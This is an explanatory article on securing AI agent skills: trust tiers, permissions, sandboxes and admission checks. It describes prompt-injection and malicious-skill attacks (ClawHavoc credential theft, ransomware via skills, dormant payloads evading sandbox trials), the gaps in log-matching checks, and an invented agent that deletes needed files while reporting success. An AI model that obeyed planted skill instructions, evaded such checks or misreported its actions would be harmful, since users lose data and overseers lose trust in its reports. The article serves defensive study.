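# Trust tiers, permissions and sandboxes for the learned skills of AI agents

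## What an agent skill is and how it comes to act

An agent skill is a stored, reusable procedure that an AI agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. The agent is a large language model connected to a host program, which gives the model its input text, runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results. The host program lets the agent read and delete files, browse the web, run code and send messages. A skill adds know-how, such as how to fill in a PDF form or how a particular company deploys its website. It may consist of written instructions, program code or both.

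Without skills, an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug many times still starts from scratch on the next one, because it doesn't retain what it worked out in earlier sessions. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives this as the main reason for storing procedures. The practice spread quickly after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a packaging format named Agent Skills in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted the format, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, and that community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of packages.

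A loaded skill usually acts with all the authority of the agent that loaded it. Researchers and vendors have proposed three kinds of limit on that authority. Trust tiers are fixed levels that set how freely a skill may act. Permission scoping sets which tools, files and network addresses it may touch. A sandbox is an environment that isolates running code, and any damage it does, from the rest of the machine. Where each limit can be applied depends on what a skill consists of and when it starts to have effects.

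### The four parts of a skill

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes the agent's current observations and its goal and returns 1 if the skill fits the situation and 0 if it does not.
- π, the policy, maps the observations and the history of the session to the next action, or to a call on another skill.
- T, the termination condition, determines from the observations, the history and the goal whether the skill has finished, in success or in failure.
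- R, the callable interface, gives the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's test machines, whose disks keep filling up. It finds that deleting files older than seven days from a temporary folder frees enough space, and it saves the procedure as a skill. C is "the disk is nearly full". π lists the files in the folder and deletes the old ones. T is "there is enough free space again", and R is the name `free-disk-space` and the number of gigabytes freed.

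The definition builds on the "options" of reinforcement learning, which combine a starting condition (C), a policy (π) and a stopping condition (T). Jiang and colleagues add an interface, so that the agent or another skill can call the procedure by name. They justify the list by describing what is lost when a part is removed. Without C, nothing indicates when to use the skill; without T, a caller can't tell when to resume; and without π, only a label remains. π can be a page of English, a Python function or a neural network.

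A tool, such as a web search or a file-write function, is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. A plan serves one task in one session, and a person or program must interpret it before it has any effect. A skill differs from a memory in that it records how to act rather than events or facts.

None of the four parts states what a skill may access or change. The six-part definition in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it includes the tools a skill needs and its intended effects. A host program could compare these with what it allows. The packages that people actually install give the host much less information to check.

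### Three loading steps

A package in the Agent Skills format is a folder with one mandatory file, SKILL.md, which contains a short header followed by instructions in prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the header must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The agent loads the package in three steps, chiefly to save space in the model's context, the limited text the model works from.

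At startup, the host program places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes any request. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation gives the length as about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The model receives nothing else from the package at this stage, but the descriptions already influence it, because it compares each request with them and picks the skill that seems to fit. No separate program decides which skill applies. Li and colleagues observe that because selection depends on text the skill's author wrote, an author can word a description to attract valuable tasks.

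The second step occurs when a request matches a skill. If a user asks for the text of a PDF, the agent opens the SKILL.md file of its PDF skill and loads the whole body into the context. *Agent Skills for Large Language Models* (Xu and Yan, 2026) describes this text as a hidden message, visible to the model but not shown on the user's screen. The instructions then steer what the agent does. Even a package with no code can cause harm at this point, because the model can carry out an instruction such as "delete this folder" with tools the agent already has.

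Bundled scripts normally run only at the third step, when the instructions call for them. The agent reads reference files into its context, but it runs scripts through the command line and gets back only their output, perhaps just "Validation passed". Keeping the source code out of the context saves tokens, but it also means that a careful model doesn't see malicious code that it would have refused to run.

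Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows an exception to this order. A skill's author can embed a shell command in SKILL.md, and the host program runs the command and pastes the output into the file before the model sees any of it, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains. Code then runs at the second step, before any judgement by the model. An administrator can switch the feature off for skills that users, projects and plug-ins supply.

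The format has no field that corresponds to T, so the model has to infer from the instructions when the job is done. In Claude Code, the instructions stay in the context for the rest of the session, even after the job is finished.

### Three origins

Some skills come from a known author, such as a colleague, the user or the agent's vendor. Jiang and colleagues note that these skills are easier to validate and that someone is accountable for them, but that each one takes human labour. Other skills come from strangers. ClawHub, the public registry for an agent named OpenClaw, grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch, and Li and colleagues find that the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. Agents also create skills themselves by distilling them from their own runs or from demonstrations. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills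 on the code-hosting site GitHub, also lists both human expertise and records of past runs as sources of skills.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, set the pattern for learned skills. One component proposed increasingly difficult tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a small JavaScript program, ran it in the game and checked whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the agent stored the program in a library with a plain-language description. For later tasks, it retrieved the programs whose descriptions matched most closely. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) credits the library with a 3.3-fold gain in the number of distinct items the agent obtained. Minecraft suited this trial and error because the game itself shows whether a program worked and a failed attempt does no harm outside it.

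Newer systems write SKILL.md packages. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent uses a rough or human-written skill to attempt a batch of tasks (200 spreadsheet problems in the main experiment). The system records every run and marks it as a success or a failure. Other copies of the model then study the runs one at a time and propose edits to the skill. For a failed run, the copy inspects the files, compares the output with the correct answer and tests possible fixes. The system discards any failure that the copy cannot explain.

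The model next merges the proposals in groups, then merges the results in the same way until a single edit remains. With groups of size B, a pool of N proposals needs ⌈log_B N⌉ rounds, so 100 proposals in groups of ten need two. The merging prompt tells the model to favour edits that recur across runs and drop one-off fixes, because a lesson from many independent runs probably reflects the task and not an accident. The output is an ordinary, readable skill folder, and the model's weights do not change. Fixed rules reject edits to files that do not exist, hold back edits that conflict and check the format of the result. None of these rules checks what the skill might do to a machine that differs from those in the training runs.

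Commercial agents also learn skills, and from far fewer runs. Claude Code's /run-skill-generator command gets a software project running from a clean start, then saves the working installation commands, settings and launch script in the project as a skill. Later sessions and any other agents working on the project follow that skill.

A skill can have both human and learned origins. Trace2Skill can start from a human-written skill and rewrite parts of it, and users can publish what their agents have learned. Anthropic advises people to use only skills that they created themselves or obtained from Anthropic. A skill learned by a user's own agent would presumably count as the user's creation, even if nobody has read it.

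The skills described so far are files, but developers can also train a procedure into the model. AgentTuning, for example, collected runs by GPT-4 and trained smaller Llama models on them, and Skill0 internalises skills through reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues class such skills as opaque. They have no SKILL.md to scan, script to read, version to sign or folder to delete if the skill turns out to be bad, so controls that inspect or load files cannot be applied to them. Limits on the agent's actions, such as a sandbox without network access, still apply because they do not depend on where an action came from.

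### Malice, flaws and mis-generalisation

Malice is the best-documented cause of harm from skills. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers placed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026. The main payload stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other systems. Jiang and colleagues report that 91% of the malicious skills also contained prompt injection, text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction, so that the agent itself helped with the theft.

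A skill written in good faith can also have a flaw that someone else exploits. For example, a skill might read web pages and hold a company's login details. An attacker who controls a page can plant instructions there, and the agent may follow them with the skill's privileges. Nobody has tampered with the skill, so checks on its author or its files would find nothing wrong. Flaws of various kinds seem to be common. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The scan counted weaknesses, so it gives little indication of how many have been exploited.

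A mis-generalised skill works where the agent learned it but does the wrong thing elsewhere, even without an attacker. The invented disk-cleaning skill is an example. On the test machines, everything in the temporary folder was disposable, so each run freed space without deleting anything needed. The agent then uses the skill on a production machine, where a team keeps the only copy of some results in a folder with the same name. When the disk fills up, C returns 1, the agent deletes the results because they are eight days old, and T reports success.

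The mistake lies in C, which should have been "the disk is nearly full and nobody needs the old files in this folder". The second half was true on every test machine, so no number of runs on those machines could have revealed that it mattered. Badhe and colleagues describe learning as cutting a useful stretch out of a past run and inferring the range of situations where it stays valid. The agent can base that inference only on situations the runs contained. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a skill can summarise a past task accurately and still be of no use if the procedure no longer applies. Jiang and colleagues add that agents practising alone may settle on procedures that succeed because of some quirk of the environment. How often learned skills go wrong has to be measured, and most measurements so far concern malicious skills. The threat lists also focus on attacks.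 Li and colleagues build all nineteen of their scenarios around an adversary. Of the six threat categories in Jiang and colleagues' survey, only leakage between teams that share a skill library could easily happen by accident.

### Why the agent's full authority comes along

Li and colleagues write 𝒜 for the set of all actions open to the agent and 𝒟 for the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and header. A user who installs the skill has at best read about the actions in 𝒟, but the skill gets access to all of 𝒜. They say that one approval holds for all later sessions, covers both reversible and irreversible actions, and remains valid if the skill's content later changes. In December 2025, security researchers used the gap between declared and permitted actions to run live ransomware from a skill. After a single approval, the skill could read and write files, download code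 and open network connections without another prompt.

Once a skill's instructions are in the context, the model reads them along with everything else there, and any command it then issues is the agent's own. Scripts the agent starts run with the user's local privileges. In Claude Code, the tools listed in the header's optional allowed-tools field run without asking the user. All other tools remain available under the user's general settings, so the field does not limit which tools the skill can use, despite its name.

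Full authority therefore means whatever access the host program gives the agent, which varies. Skills used through Anthropic's API run in a container with no network access. In Claude Code, Anthropic says, the same skill has the network access of any other program on the computer, though the user's permission settings still apply and optional isolation modes exist. Li and colleagues' claim that one approval unlocks everything is about right for a user who has switched off the permission prompts, but too strong for a carefully configured installation.

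The host program receives the same sort of command from the same agent whether the skill behind it was written by a thief, written carelessly or generalised wrongly. On the invented production machine, the agent is allowed to delete files in the temporary folder because its job is to keep disks clear, so the host program receives an ordinary, permitted delete command.

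## Trust tiers: what each level lets a skill do

A trust tier is one of a few fixed levels that determine how much of a skill the host program loads and how freely the skill may act. The host program stores a level for each skill and looks it up when the agent tries to act on that skill's instructions. It can then run a delete command immediately for one skill but refuse the same command, or ask a person first, for another.

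Few agents use trust tiers so far. Jiang and colleagues list the controls in nineteen systems, and only one, Claude Code, has trust tiers. The entry for Voyager and several other agents that learn their own skills is "none". Four proposals from 2026 describe their levels in enough detail to compare. Each has four levels that run from least freedom to most, but the proposals grade different things: how much of a skill the host program loads, who vouches for it, what somebody has verified about it, and how closely people supervise it.

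### Levels that limit what a skill can reach

The tiers of Jiang and colleagues follow the loading steps. At tier 1, the model sees only the skill's name and description. At tier 2, the host program also loads the written instructions, but the skill may not act. At tier 3, the skill can call tools and run code, but only if a person approves each action or the actions run in a constrained sandbox. At tier 4, the skill acts without approval for each step, under monitoring and within preset permission boundaries.

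An untrusted skill starts at tier 1 and moves up only after a check on its provenance (where it came from and who vouches for it). The host program must raise the tier itself, because if text in the skill could trigger the change, an author could write a description that tricks the agent into loading the package at a higher tier. Jiang and colleagues describe tier 1 as free of execution risk, which is nearly right. No script can run, but the description is in the system prompt, where 1,024 characters are enough for a harmful instruction, and the agent still has all its usual tools to carry it out.

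Xu and Yan name their tiers after whoever vouched for the skill. Each tier requires more automatic checks than the one below it.

| Tier | Who has vouched | What the skill may use |
|---|---|---|
| T1, unvetted | Nobody (one automatic scan) | Instructions only, no tools, full isolation |
| T2, community-reviewed | Community auditors | Read-only tools, with user confirmation and no code execution |
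| T3, organisation-vetted | An administrator | Declared tools and limited file access, no network |
| T4, vendor-certified | The vendor | All tools, code execution and network |

Skills in the two lower tiers never run scripts. Xu and Yan justify this with a survey of 31,132 marketplace skills, in which the odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for packages with scripts as for packages with only instructions.

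Xu and Yan are inconsistent on three points that anyone building this scheme will have to settle. Their diagram and their description of the tiers allow instructions at T1, but a later paragraph limits T1 to metadata and reserves instructions for T2 and above. That paragraph also allows scripts at T3, while the diagram lists code execution only at T4. Finally, T3 restricts a skill to the tools it has declared, but only T4 requires checking that declaration against the skill's observed behaviour. At T3 the host program can still hold a skill to its list, but nobody has confirmed that the skill needs every tool on it.

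### Levels that decide when a person steps in

An irreversible action is one whose effects the host program cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, builds a scheme around these actions. Reversible changes go into a buffer, from which the host program can commit them or roll them back. For irreversible actions, the skill's verification level decides whether the host program stops to ask:

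- **Unverified** is the default. Every irreversible action needs approval, even if the skill declared it in advance.
- **Declared** means that a signer whom the operator trusts has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the list in its manifest, the part of the package that states what the skill needs. Irreversible actions on the list go ahead without a prompt. Others still need approval.
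- **Tested** adds a trial run among agents whose prompts push them towards destructive actions. The skill passes if the log of approved actions matches the changes to the files. The host program repeats this comparison during use and ends the session if it fails.
- **Formal** adds a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational.

Metere's scheme would reserve approval prompts for unverified skills, because an operator who has to approve every irreversible action soon approves them without reading. A signature alone does not raise a skill above "unverified", because it proves who signed the package but not how it behaves.

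The scheme has four levels, but the number of prompts changes only between "unverified" and "declared". Testing and proof add assurance without reducing the prompts further. The whole reduction therefore depends on the judgement of the person who read the skill, which is the weakest evidence above the default. Metere also gives two rules for an action missing from the manifest. In one passage the host program refuses the action, and in another it sends the action for approval. Under the second rule, an operator who may be tired of prompts decides whether a skill can act outside its declared folder.

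*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a company whose agents and staff work from one shared collection of text files. Each skill has a place on a "trust gradient" that determines how closely people supervise its use. At the shadow level, the agent drafts actions but never executes them. At assist, a person approves each draft before it runs. At autonomous-sampled, the agent acts and a person spot-checks some of the results. At full, the agent acts freely, subject to a later audit.

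Each skill has its own level, so in the same sales call an agent may assess a potential customer at full and negotiate a contract at shadow. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold always need a person, whatever the skill's level. The level is stored in the header of the skill's file, where no model may change it, and ordinary code outside the model checks it when the agent acts. Only one component can call outside systems, so the check is needed only there. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the scheme does not yet control what an agent may read.

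Supervision can also depend on how well a company catches mistakes. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a deployment for software development in which a skill gets more autonomy if automatic validators fully cover the step that follows it, and less if people must still apply some of the rules by hand. A skill can therefore gain autonomy because of better checks downstream, even if the skill itself hasn't improved.

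A skill can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. A company may run a vendor-certified skill in shadow for its first month, while a skill that an agent wrote for itself may have a perfect record but no one to vouch for it. The choice of scale also reflects the harm its designers had in mind. Vouching mainly guards against malice, and Xu and Yan base the case for their tiers chiefly on marketplace scans and confirmed attacks. They mention unintentional failures, such as outdated instructions, but present no measurements of them. Human approval applies whatever the cause of the harm, but it helps only if the person can recognise a bad action.

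### The disk-cleaning skill in each scheme

The invented disk-cleaning skill shows how the levels work in practice. Suppose it has worked thirty times on the test machines, its manifest lists deletion in the temporary folder, and it now reaches the production machine, which holds the team's only copy of some results. In the table, each scheme is assumed to treat the new skill as untrusted at first.

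| Scheme | First level | What the skill could do there | After approval or a good record | What it could do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Tier 1, metadata only | Appear in the list of skills | Tier 4, autonomous execution | Delete the results, if the preset boundaries include the folder |
| Xu and Yan | T1, unvetted | Delete nothing, since it has no tools | T3, organisation-vetted | Delete the results with a declared tool, if its file access covers the folder |
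| Metere | Unverified | Delete files only with approval | Declared or tested | Delete the results without a prompt |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Shadow | Draft the deletion but not run it | Autonomous-sampled or full | Delete the results, which a person might notice afterwards |

At the higher trust levels, the team loses its results under every scheme. The boundaries do not prevent this, because an administrator who was familiar with the skill from the test machines would give it access to the temporary folder.

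At the levels that require approval, the outcome depends on what the operator sees. A prompt to delete 200 files older than seven days looks like the thirty prompts the operator rightly accepted before. To catch a mistake, the operator would have to read the file names and know that one of them matters. An audit would reveal the loss only after the files were gone.

Metere's trial run would not expose the fault either, because it checks whether the log matches the changes to the files, and the disk-cleaning skill deletes exactly the files that the log records. Metere calls this comparison necessary but not sufficient for safety. The comparison shows whether the approval mechanism worked, not whether the approved action was wise.

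All four schemes assign a trust level to each skill regardless of the kind of machine it runs on. That seems wrong for a skill that is safe on some machines and harmful on others. A company could run the disk-cleaning skill at the full level on test machines, but return it to shadow on production machines until someone had checked what the folder holds there. This would require extra reviews, but they would happen where the skill's past successes are no longer good evidence that it is safe.

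### Why the instruction tier collapses

In Jiang and colleagues' scheme, Tier 2 lets the model read a skill's instructions but does not yet let the skill act. Agents have trouble keeping reading and acting separate, because the model can use tools it already has to carry out an instruction it reads, such as an order to delete a folder.

Jiang and colleagues concede that tier 2 effectively becomes tier 3 unless the host program separates reading from acting. But tier 3 requires approval for each action or a constrained sandbox, and tier 2 requires neither. Without that separation, a tier 2 skill may therefore effectively reach tier 4, unless the user's general settings require approval.

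Their remedy is a read-only mode while the instructions load, with a separate approval channel for tools. Claude Code keeps the instructions in the context after the job is done, so a read-only mode that ended with loading would only delay the delete command. The approval channel would have to cover every later action for as long as the instructions remained, and the user would then see about as many prompts under tier 2 as under tier 3. T1 in Xu and Yan's scheme has the same problem if the agent loads a T1 skill's instructions. "No tool access" then has to mean that the whole agent loses its tools, because the skill has none of its own.

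Larsen and Moghaddam propose a stricter design for emails and other outside material, in which the component that reads the material cannot act. A worker without login details reads the raw text and writes drafts into quarantine. A separate program holds the login details and carries out actions after checking the skill's level. The drafts eventually reach agents that can act, so someone must still screen them for planted instructions, and Larsen and Moghaddam expect this screening never to end.

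Existing agents are far from this separation. Li and colleagues report that an active skill's instructions enter the context with the same standing as the system prompt, which the model generally doesn't let a user's later messages override. Nothing marks the skill's instructions as untrusted. An audit of eleven agent frameworks in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) found that eight had configurable approval layers, but the text of SKILL.md reaches the model without validation or any record of which skill it came from.

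The missing record weakens every scheme that assigns each skill its own level. Xu and Yan apply a tier's limits while a skill is active, and Metere ties the prompts to the skill that forms the active context. If an unvetted skill and a vendor-certified one are both in the context, a command resulting from the unvetted text may be attributed to the certified skill. A host program could apply the lowest tier of any skill in the context, but then opening one unvetted skill would restrict everything else in the session.

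Li and colleagues point out that a skill with write access can also change the files in the project folder and the user's profile from which agents commonly read standing guidance. The new guidance then influences later sessions in which nobody has loaded the skill, so no tier applies to that guidance. Any level that permits writing therefore needs special rules for these files.

### Skills that the agent wrote itself

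Learned skills are hard to place in a scheme that ranks skills by who vouches for them, because they have no outside author. Xu and Yan put self-taught skills through their checks but do not assign them a tier. Under their requirements, such a skill would start at T1 and could reach T3 if it passed three automatic checks and an administrator approved it. It would be unlikely to hold T2 or T4, because a private procedure for one company's machines attracts neither a community audit nor a vendor's review. The skill would therefore go from having no tools at T1 to having declared tools and file access at T3, with no intermediate stage for trying it out.

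Metere treats a self-generated skill as one of three adversaries, alongside attackers who publish malicious packages and attackers who plant instructions in documents. The agent may not be malicious, but Metere argues that the host program cannot tell the difference when the skill runs. Metere's design therefore fixes the set of loaded skills before the session begins. A skill that the agent writes during a session has to wait for a restart and stays unverified until a person acts. This rule would hold back the disk-cleaning skill, but it would also stop an agent from reusing a new skill in the same session.

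Nous Research's Hermes Agent takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can create skills and modify or delete any skill it has, and these changes need human approval only if the user switches that option on. Skills that come with a code repository load only after the user has declared the repository trusted. A vendor blog post, MolTrust's *hermes skill trust*, reproduces the installation policy, which combines a skill's origin (builtin, trusted, community or agent-created) with a scanner's verdict. If the verdict is "caution", Hermes blocks a community skill but admits an agent-created one. If it is "dangerous", Hermes blocks even a skill from a trusted outside source, but asks the user about an agent-created one.

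This leniency toward the user's own agent makes sense if the danger is a hostile stranger, but less sense if the agent distilled the skill from web pages that an attacker had prepared. The choice of policy hardly matters for a mis-generalised skill, because a scanner would probably find nothing suspicious in a procedure that deletes old temporary files.

The trust gradient suits learned skills better, because shadow and assist require no one to vouch for the skill. An agent can draft deletions on the production machine for a month while staff compare the drafts with what they would have done. But Larsen and Moghaddam let agents revise the body of a skill as results come in and protect only the field that holds its level, so a skill could earn full autonomy with one procedure and keep it after the procedure changes. Metere prevents this by tying verification to the skill's exact content, so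 that any change cancels the verification.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme specifically for learned skills, which sorts the skills an agent distils into cold, warm and hot. A cold skill is kept on record. It becomes warm when it passes checks on its own, including a replay on tasks that weren't used to create it, and hot when it improves results in combination with the other hot skills. Promotion depends on measured usefulness instead of someone vouching for the skill. The agent sees only hot skills, so cold and warm skills are treated the same in use. The scheme controls which skills influence the agent but doesn't limit what those skills do, because a hot skill has whatever authority the agent has.

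### A few fixed levels or a score

Metere argues that a host program should give each skill a fixed trust level rather than a continuous score. With a score, the agent could argue its way to slightly more permission, and then slightly more again. A fixed level also requires somebody to make a definite decision, which others can audit and revoke in one step.

The case for a number is that levels discard information. A skill that has succeeded once and a skill that has succeeded a hundred times may share the label "tested". *Learning by Doing* (2026) keeps them apart with a "trust value" for skills that agents compile from their own runs. It is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate behind a limited number of trials. If all n trials succeeded, the formula reduces to

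trust value = n / (n + 3.84).

The value is 0.21 after one success, 0.89 after thirty and 0.96 after a hundred. One failure in thirty trials lowers it to 0.83. Only uses with a strongly verified outcome count as trials, so a success that the agent merely reports does not raise the value. This answers much of Metere's first objection. An agent can argue its way to a higher score only if the score depends on what the agent claims, and a level that the agent could edit would be just as weak.

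Such a precise value can mislead. The disk-cleaning skill's thirty successes give it a value of 0.89, but they all come from the test machines, and the formula treats them as independent evidence about every machine. If the verifier checks only whether disk space is free, the run that destroys the team's results counts as another success, and the value rises slightly. *Learning by Doing* cautions that trials link outcomes to versions of a skill, and that only a controlled evaluation can establish what the skill caused. A good skill that rarely runs also keeps a low value for a long time.

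A trust system can combine scores and levels. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) computes a score between 0 and 1 and divides it at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 into four levels, from unsigned to formally verified. A company can then require at least the third level for production use. Because the score can decay over time, a neglected skill may drop a level automatically, which a fixed label does not allow. The cutoffs bring back some of the coarseness of levels, since skills scoring 0.74 and 0.76 get different levels. A skill's permissions can also change when its score drifts past a cutoff, without the deliberate decision that Metere wants.

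The host program ultimately has to run a command, refuse it or ask, so fixed levels suit the permission itself better than a score does. Metere's point about auditing is a good reason to have a named person grant the higher levels. A score is better for summarising the evidence that this person considers. It could also support a different threshold for each kind of action, such as a much higher one for deleting files than for listing them. A single level per skill cannot do that without special rules like those that Larsen and Moghaddam add for refunds and contracts.

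### Which schemes have undergone tests

None of the four proposals has evidence that its levels reduce harm. Jiang and colleagues propose theirs as a model to adopt. Xu and Yan call their framework a governance proposal without empirical validation and say its value is in making assumptions about trust explicit and testable. Larsen and Moghaddam describe their work as a position paper that nobody has yet benchmarked.

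Metere reports experiments with a reference implementation that Metere's own firm, Enclawed, develops. In 27,000 simulated runs, groups of agents with destructive roles worked on collections of up to 200 files. Some runs were clean, and in others the experimenter inserted one of four faults, such as a file change that bypassed the approval step or a false entry in the log. Comparing the log with the files caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the comparison works, although a mechanical check should do well on the kinds of faults it was designed to detect. The runs provide no evidence for the levels, because the simulated approver approved every irreversible action. They could not show whether operators pay more attention when they receive fewer prompts, which is the main benefit Metere claims.

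The best measurements of a tier scheme come from Shang and colleagues. Their agent worked through five rounds of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and distilled new skills after each round. When it admitted every skill, its success rate peaked in the third round and ended only 2 percentage points above where it started. With the cold, warm and hot levels, it improved in every round and reached 72%, 10 points above the unrestricted agent's best round, with about a fifth as many skills. The test was small, with 14 tasks for deciding promotions and 25 for the final evaluation. It also measured only whether the agent solved its tasks. Each attempt ran in its own container, so a skill that deleted something valuable would lower the score only if the deletion made the task fail.

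## Checks before a skill is admitted

A new skill has no track record, so whoever chooses its tier before the first use must rely on the package itself, the people who vouch for it, or a trial run. Xu and Yan arrange such checks into four successive verification gates, and a skill must pass all four to reach their top tier. Other researchers have built tools that perform much of this checking and have measured how often the tools make mistakes.

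### The four gates

The first check is static analysis. Without running the skill, a program searches its instructions and scripts for patterns known to signal danger, and checks the other software that the skill depends on. Typical patterns are a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, or code that reads the settings where programs keep passwords. The same input always gives the same result, but many legitimate skills contain these patterns too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, tested their patterns on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. The patterns found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, but only 71.4% of the warnings were correct. Patterns also have little to match when the attack is written in plain prose, such as an instruction to summarise the user's login keys and include the summary in the reply.

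At the second gate, a language model compares the skill's stated purpose with its instructions. It can flag, for example, a documentation skill that needlessly sends project files to an outside server. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added a model as a second stage, the share of warnings that were correct rose to 86.7%, but the share of vulnerable skills found fell to 82.5%. The check missed some skills that described a harmful action in innocent terms and some that acted only under certain conditions. Four of the eight false alarms were security-testing tools, which have to handle passwords and keys. Three runs over the same candidates gave the same verdict on 94.5% of them.

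The third check is a trial run in a sandbox. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded every network connection and file change. If a fake key turns up at an outside address, the skill has almost certainly stolen it. But a trial misses anything a skill does after the trial ends, and these runs stopped after 60 seconds. *ASTELD* (2026) describes one branch of the ClawHavoc campaign whose payloads lay dormant until the user typed particular prompts, so a trial without those prompts would have found nothing.

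Harmful text is harder to test in a sandbox than harmful code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write malicious skills and a coding agent to load each one in a sandbox. The attack worked as intended for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code, 75.8% of those that relied on planted instructions, and 62.5% of those where the instructions were in comments or invisible characters. A planted instruction that fails in the trial may still work on another day or with another model. Planted instructions also left no trace in the record of system calls, so a second model had to judge the agent's answers.

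The fourth gate compares the manifest with the behaviour observed in the trial. A PDF skill that declares only file access fails if it opens a network connection. The comparison can also show that a skill declares far more permissions than it used, although a permission will also look unnecessary if no trial input required it. The gate does not catch harm done within the declared permissions, since a skill that declares network access can use it to send stolen data. The Agent Skills format does not require a manifest, so skill authors would have to add one.

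The invented disk-cleaning skill would probably pass all four gates. Its script deletes files, but that matches its stated purpose. In a trial modelled on the test machines, it removes only old temporary files, as declared. The trial could expose the fault only if someone put valuable files in the temporary folder and checked whether they survived, and anyone who thought to do that would already suspect the problem. Xu and Yan list tests for invented procedures and cascading failures among the field's open problems, but none of their gates includes such tests.

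### Signatures and matched logs

A digital signature is a code that a signer computes from the exact bytes of a package, using a secret key. In Metere's design, it covers both the manifest and the content. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key endorsed the package and that nobody has altered it since. The host program also rejects an older signed version once it has encountered a newer one, and any manifest that states a higher verification level than its signer may grant.

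A signature from a key that the operator trusts is valid even if the signer was careless or the key was stolen. It also covers only the contents of the package, not any web page that the skill reads later.

For evidence about behaviour, Metere relies on the comparison behind the "tested" level: the observed side effects of a run must match the approved and logged actions one to one. The tester records the state of a set of files before and after the run. D is the list of changes between the two states, and S is the list of log entries for actions that were approved and reported as successful. From each entry the check keeps only the operation and its target. The run passes if

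operations and targets in D = operations and targets in S,

with repeats counted. A change with no log entry means that something bypassed the approval step or hit the wrong target. A log entry with no change means that the entry is false or that the action failed silently.

Metere lists the failures that this comparison misses. The comparison does not check content, so an agent with approval to add one line to a file can add a different line and still pass. Reading a file changes nothing, so a skill can copy data out through a channel that the log does not cover. If someone else changes the files during the run, the comparison cannot distinguish those changes from the agent's, and an attack on a file can go undetected if there is also an approved change to the same file. The failure to detect reading is the most serious. *MalSkills* (2026), which tested a detector on skills from seven registries,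 found data theft in 89.8% of the skills that its reviewers confirmed as malicious.

Besides the simulated runs with inserted faults, Metere reports a test in which ten model families wrote 4,816 harmful and 4,908 legitimate requests. A system that combined the comparison with a log and a scanner for data leaks blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests that the models had failed to make harmful, and reports that the system detected 100% of the rest. Those remaining requests each had a fault that the comparison is designed to catch, so the 100% rate is little evidence of how well the system detects other kinds of harm.

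### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Studies of public skills measure two different things, and their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The often-cited vulnerability rate of 26.1% comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, then calculated the rate for the remaining 31,132. Allowing for variation in the model's verdicts, they estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

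"Vulnerability" here covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because the detector cannot reliably tell them apart. A skill counts as vulnerable even if its only flaw is that it doesn't specify the exact version of some software it uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues found patterns they regard as strong signs of malice in 5.2% of the skills, but they did not run the skills to check whether they were malicious.

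In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 to run in a sandbox, where 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection. More than half of the 157 came from a single actor who imitated well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

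The 0.16% is a minimum, because nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and the test would have missed a payload that waited longer than a minute. Still, about thirty times as many skills looked malicious in the earlier study as were confirmed malicious in this one. *MalSkills* found a similar rate with a different method. Its detector flagged 620 of roughly 150,000 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of them, or about 0.27% of the total.

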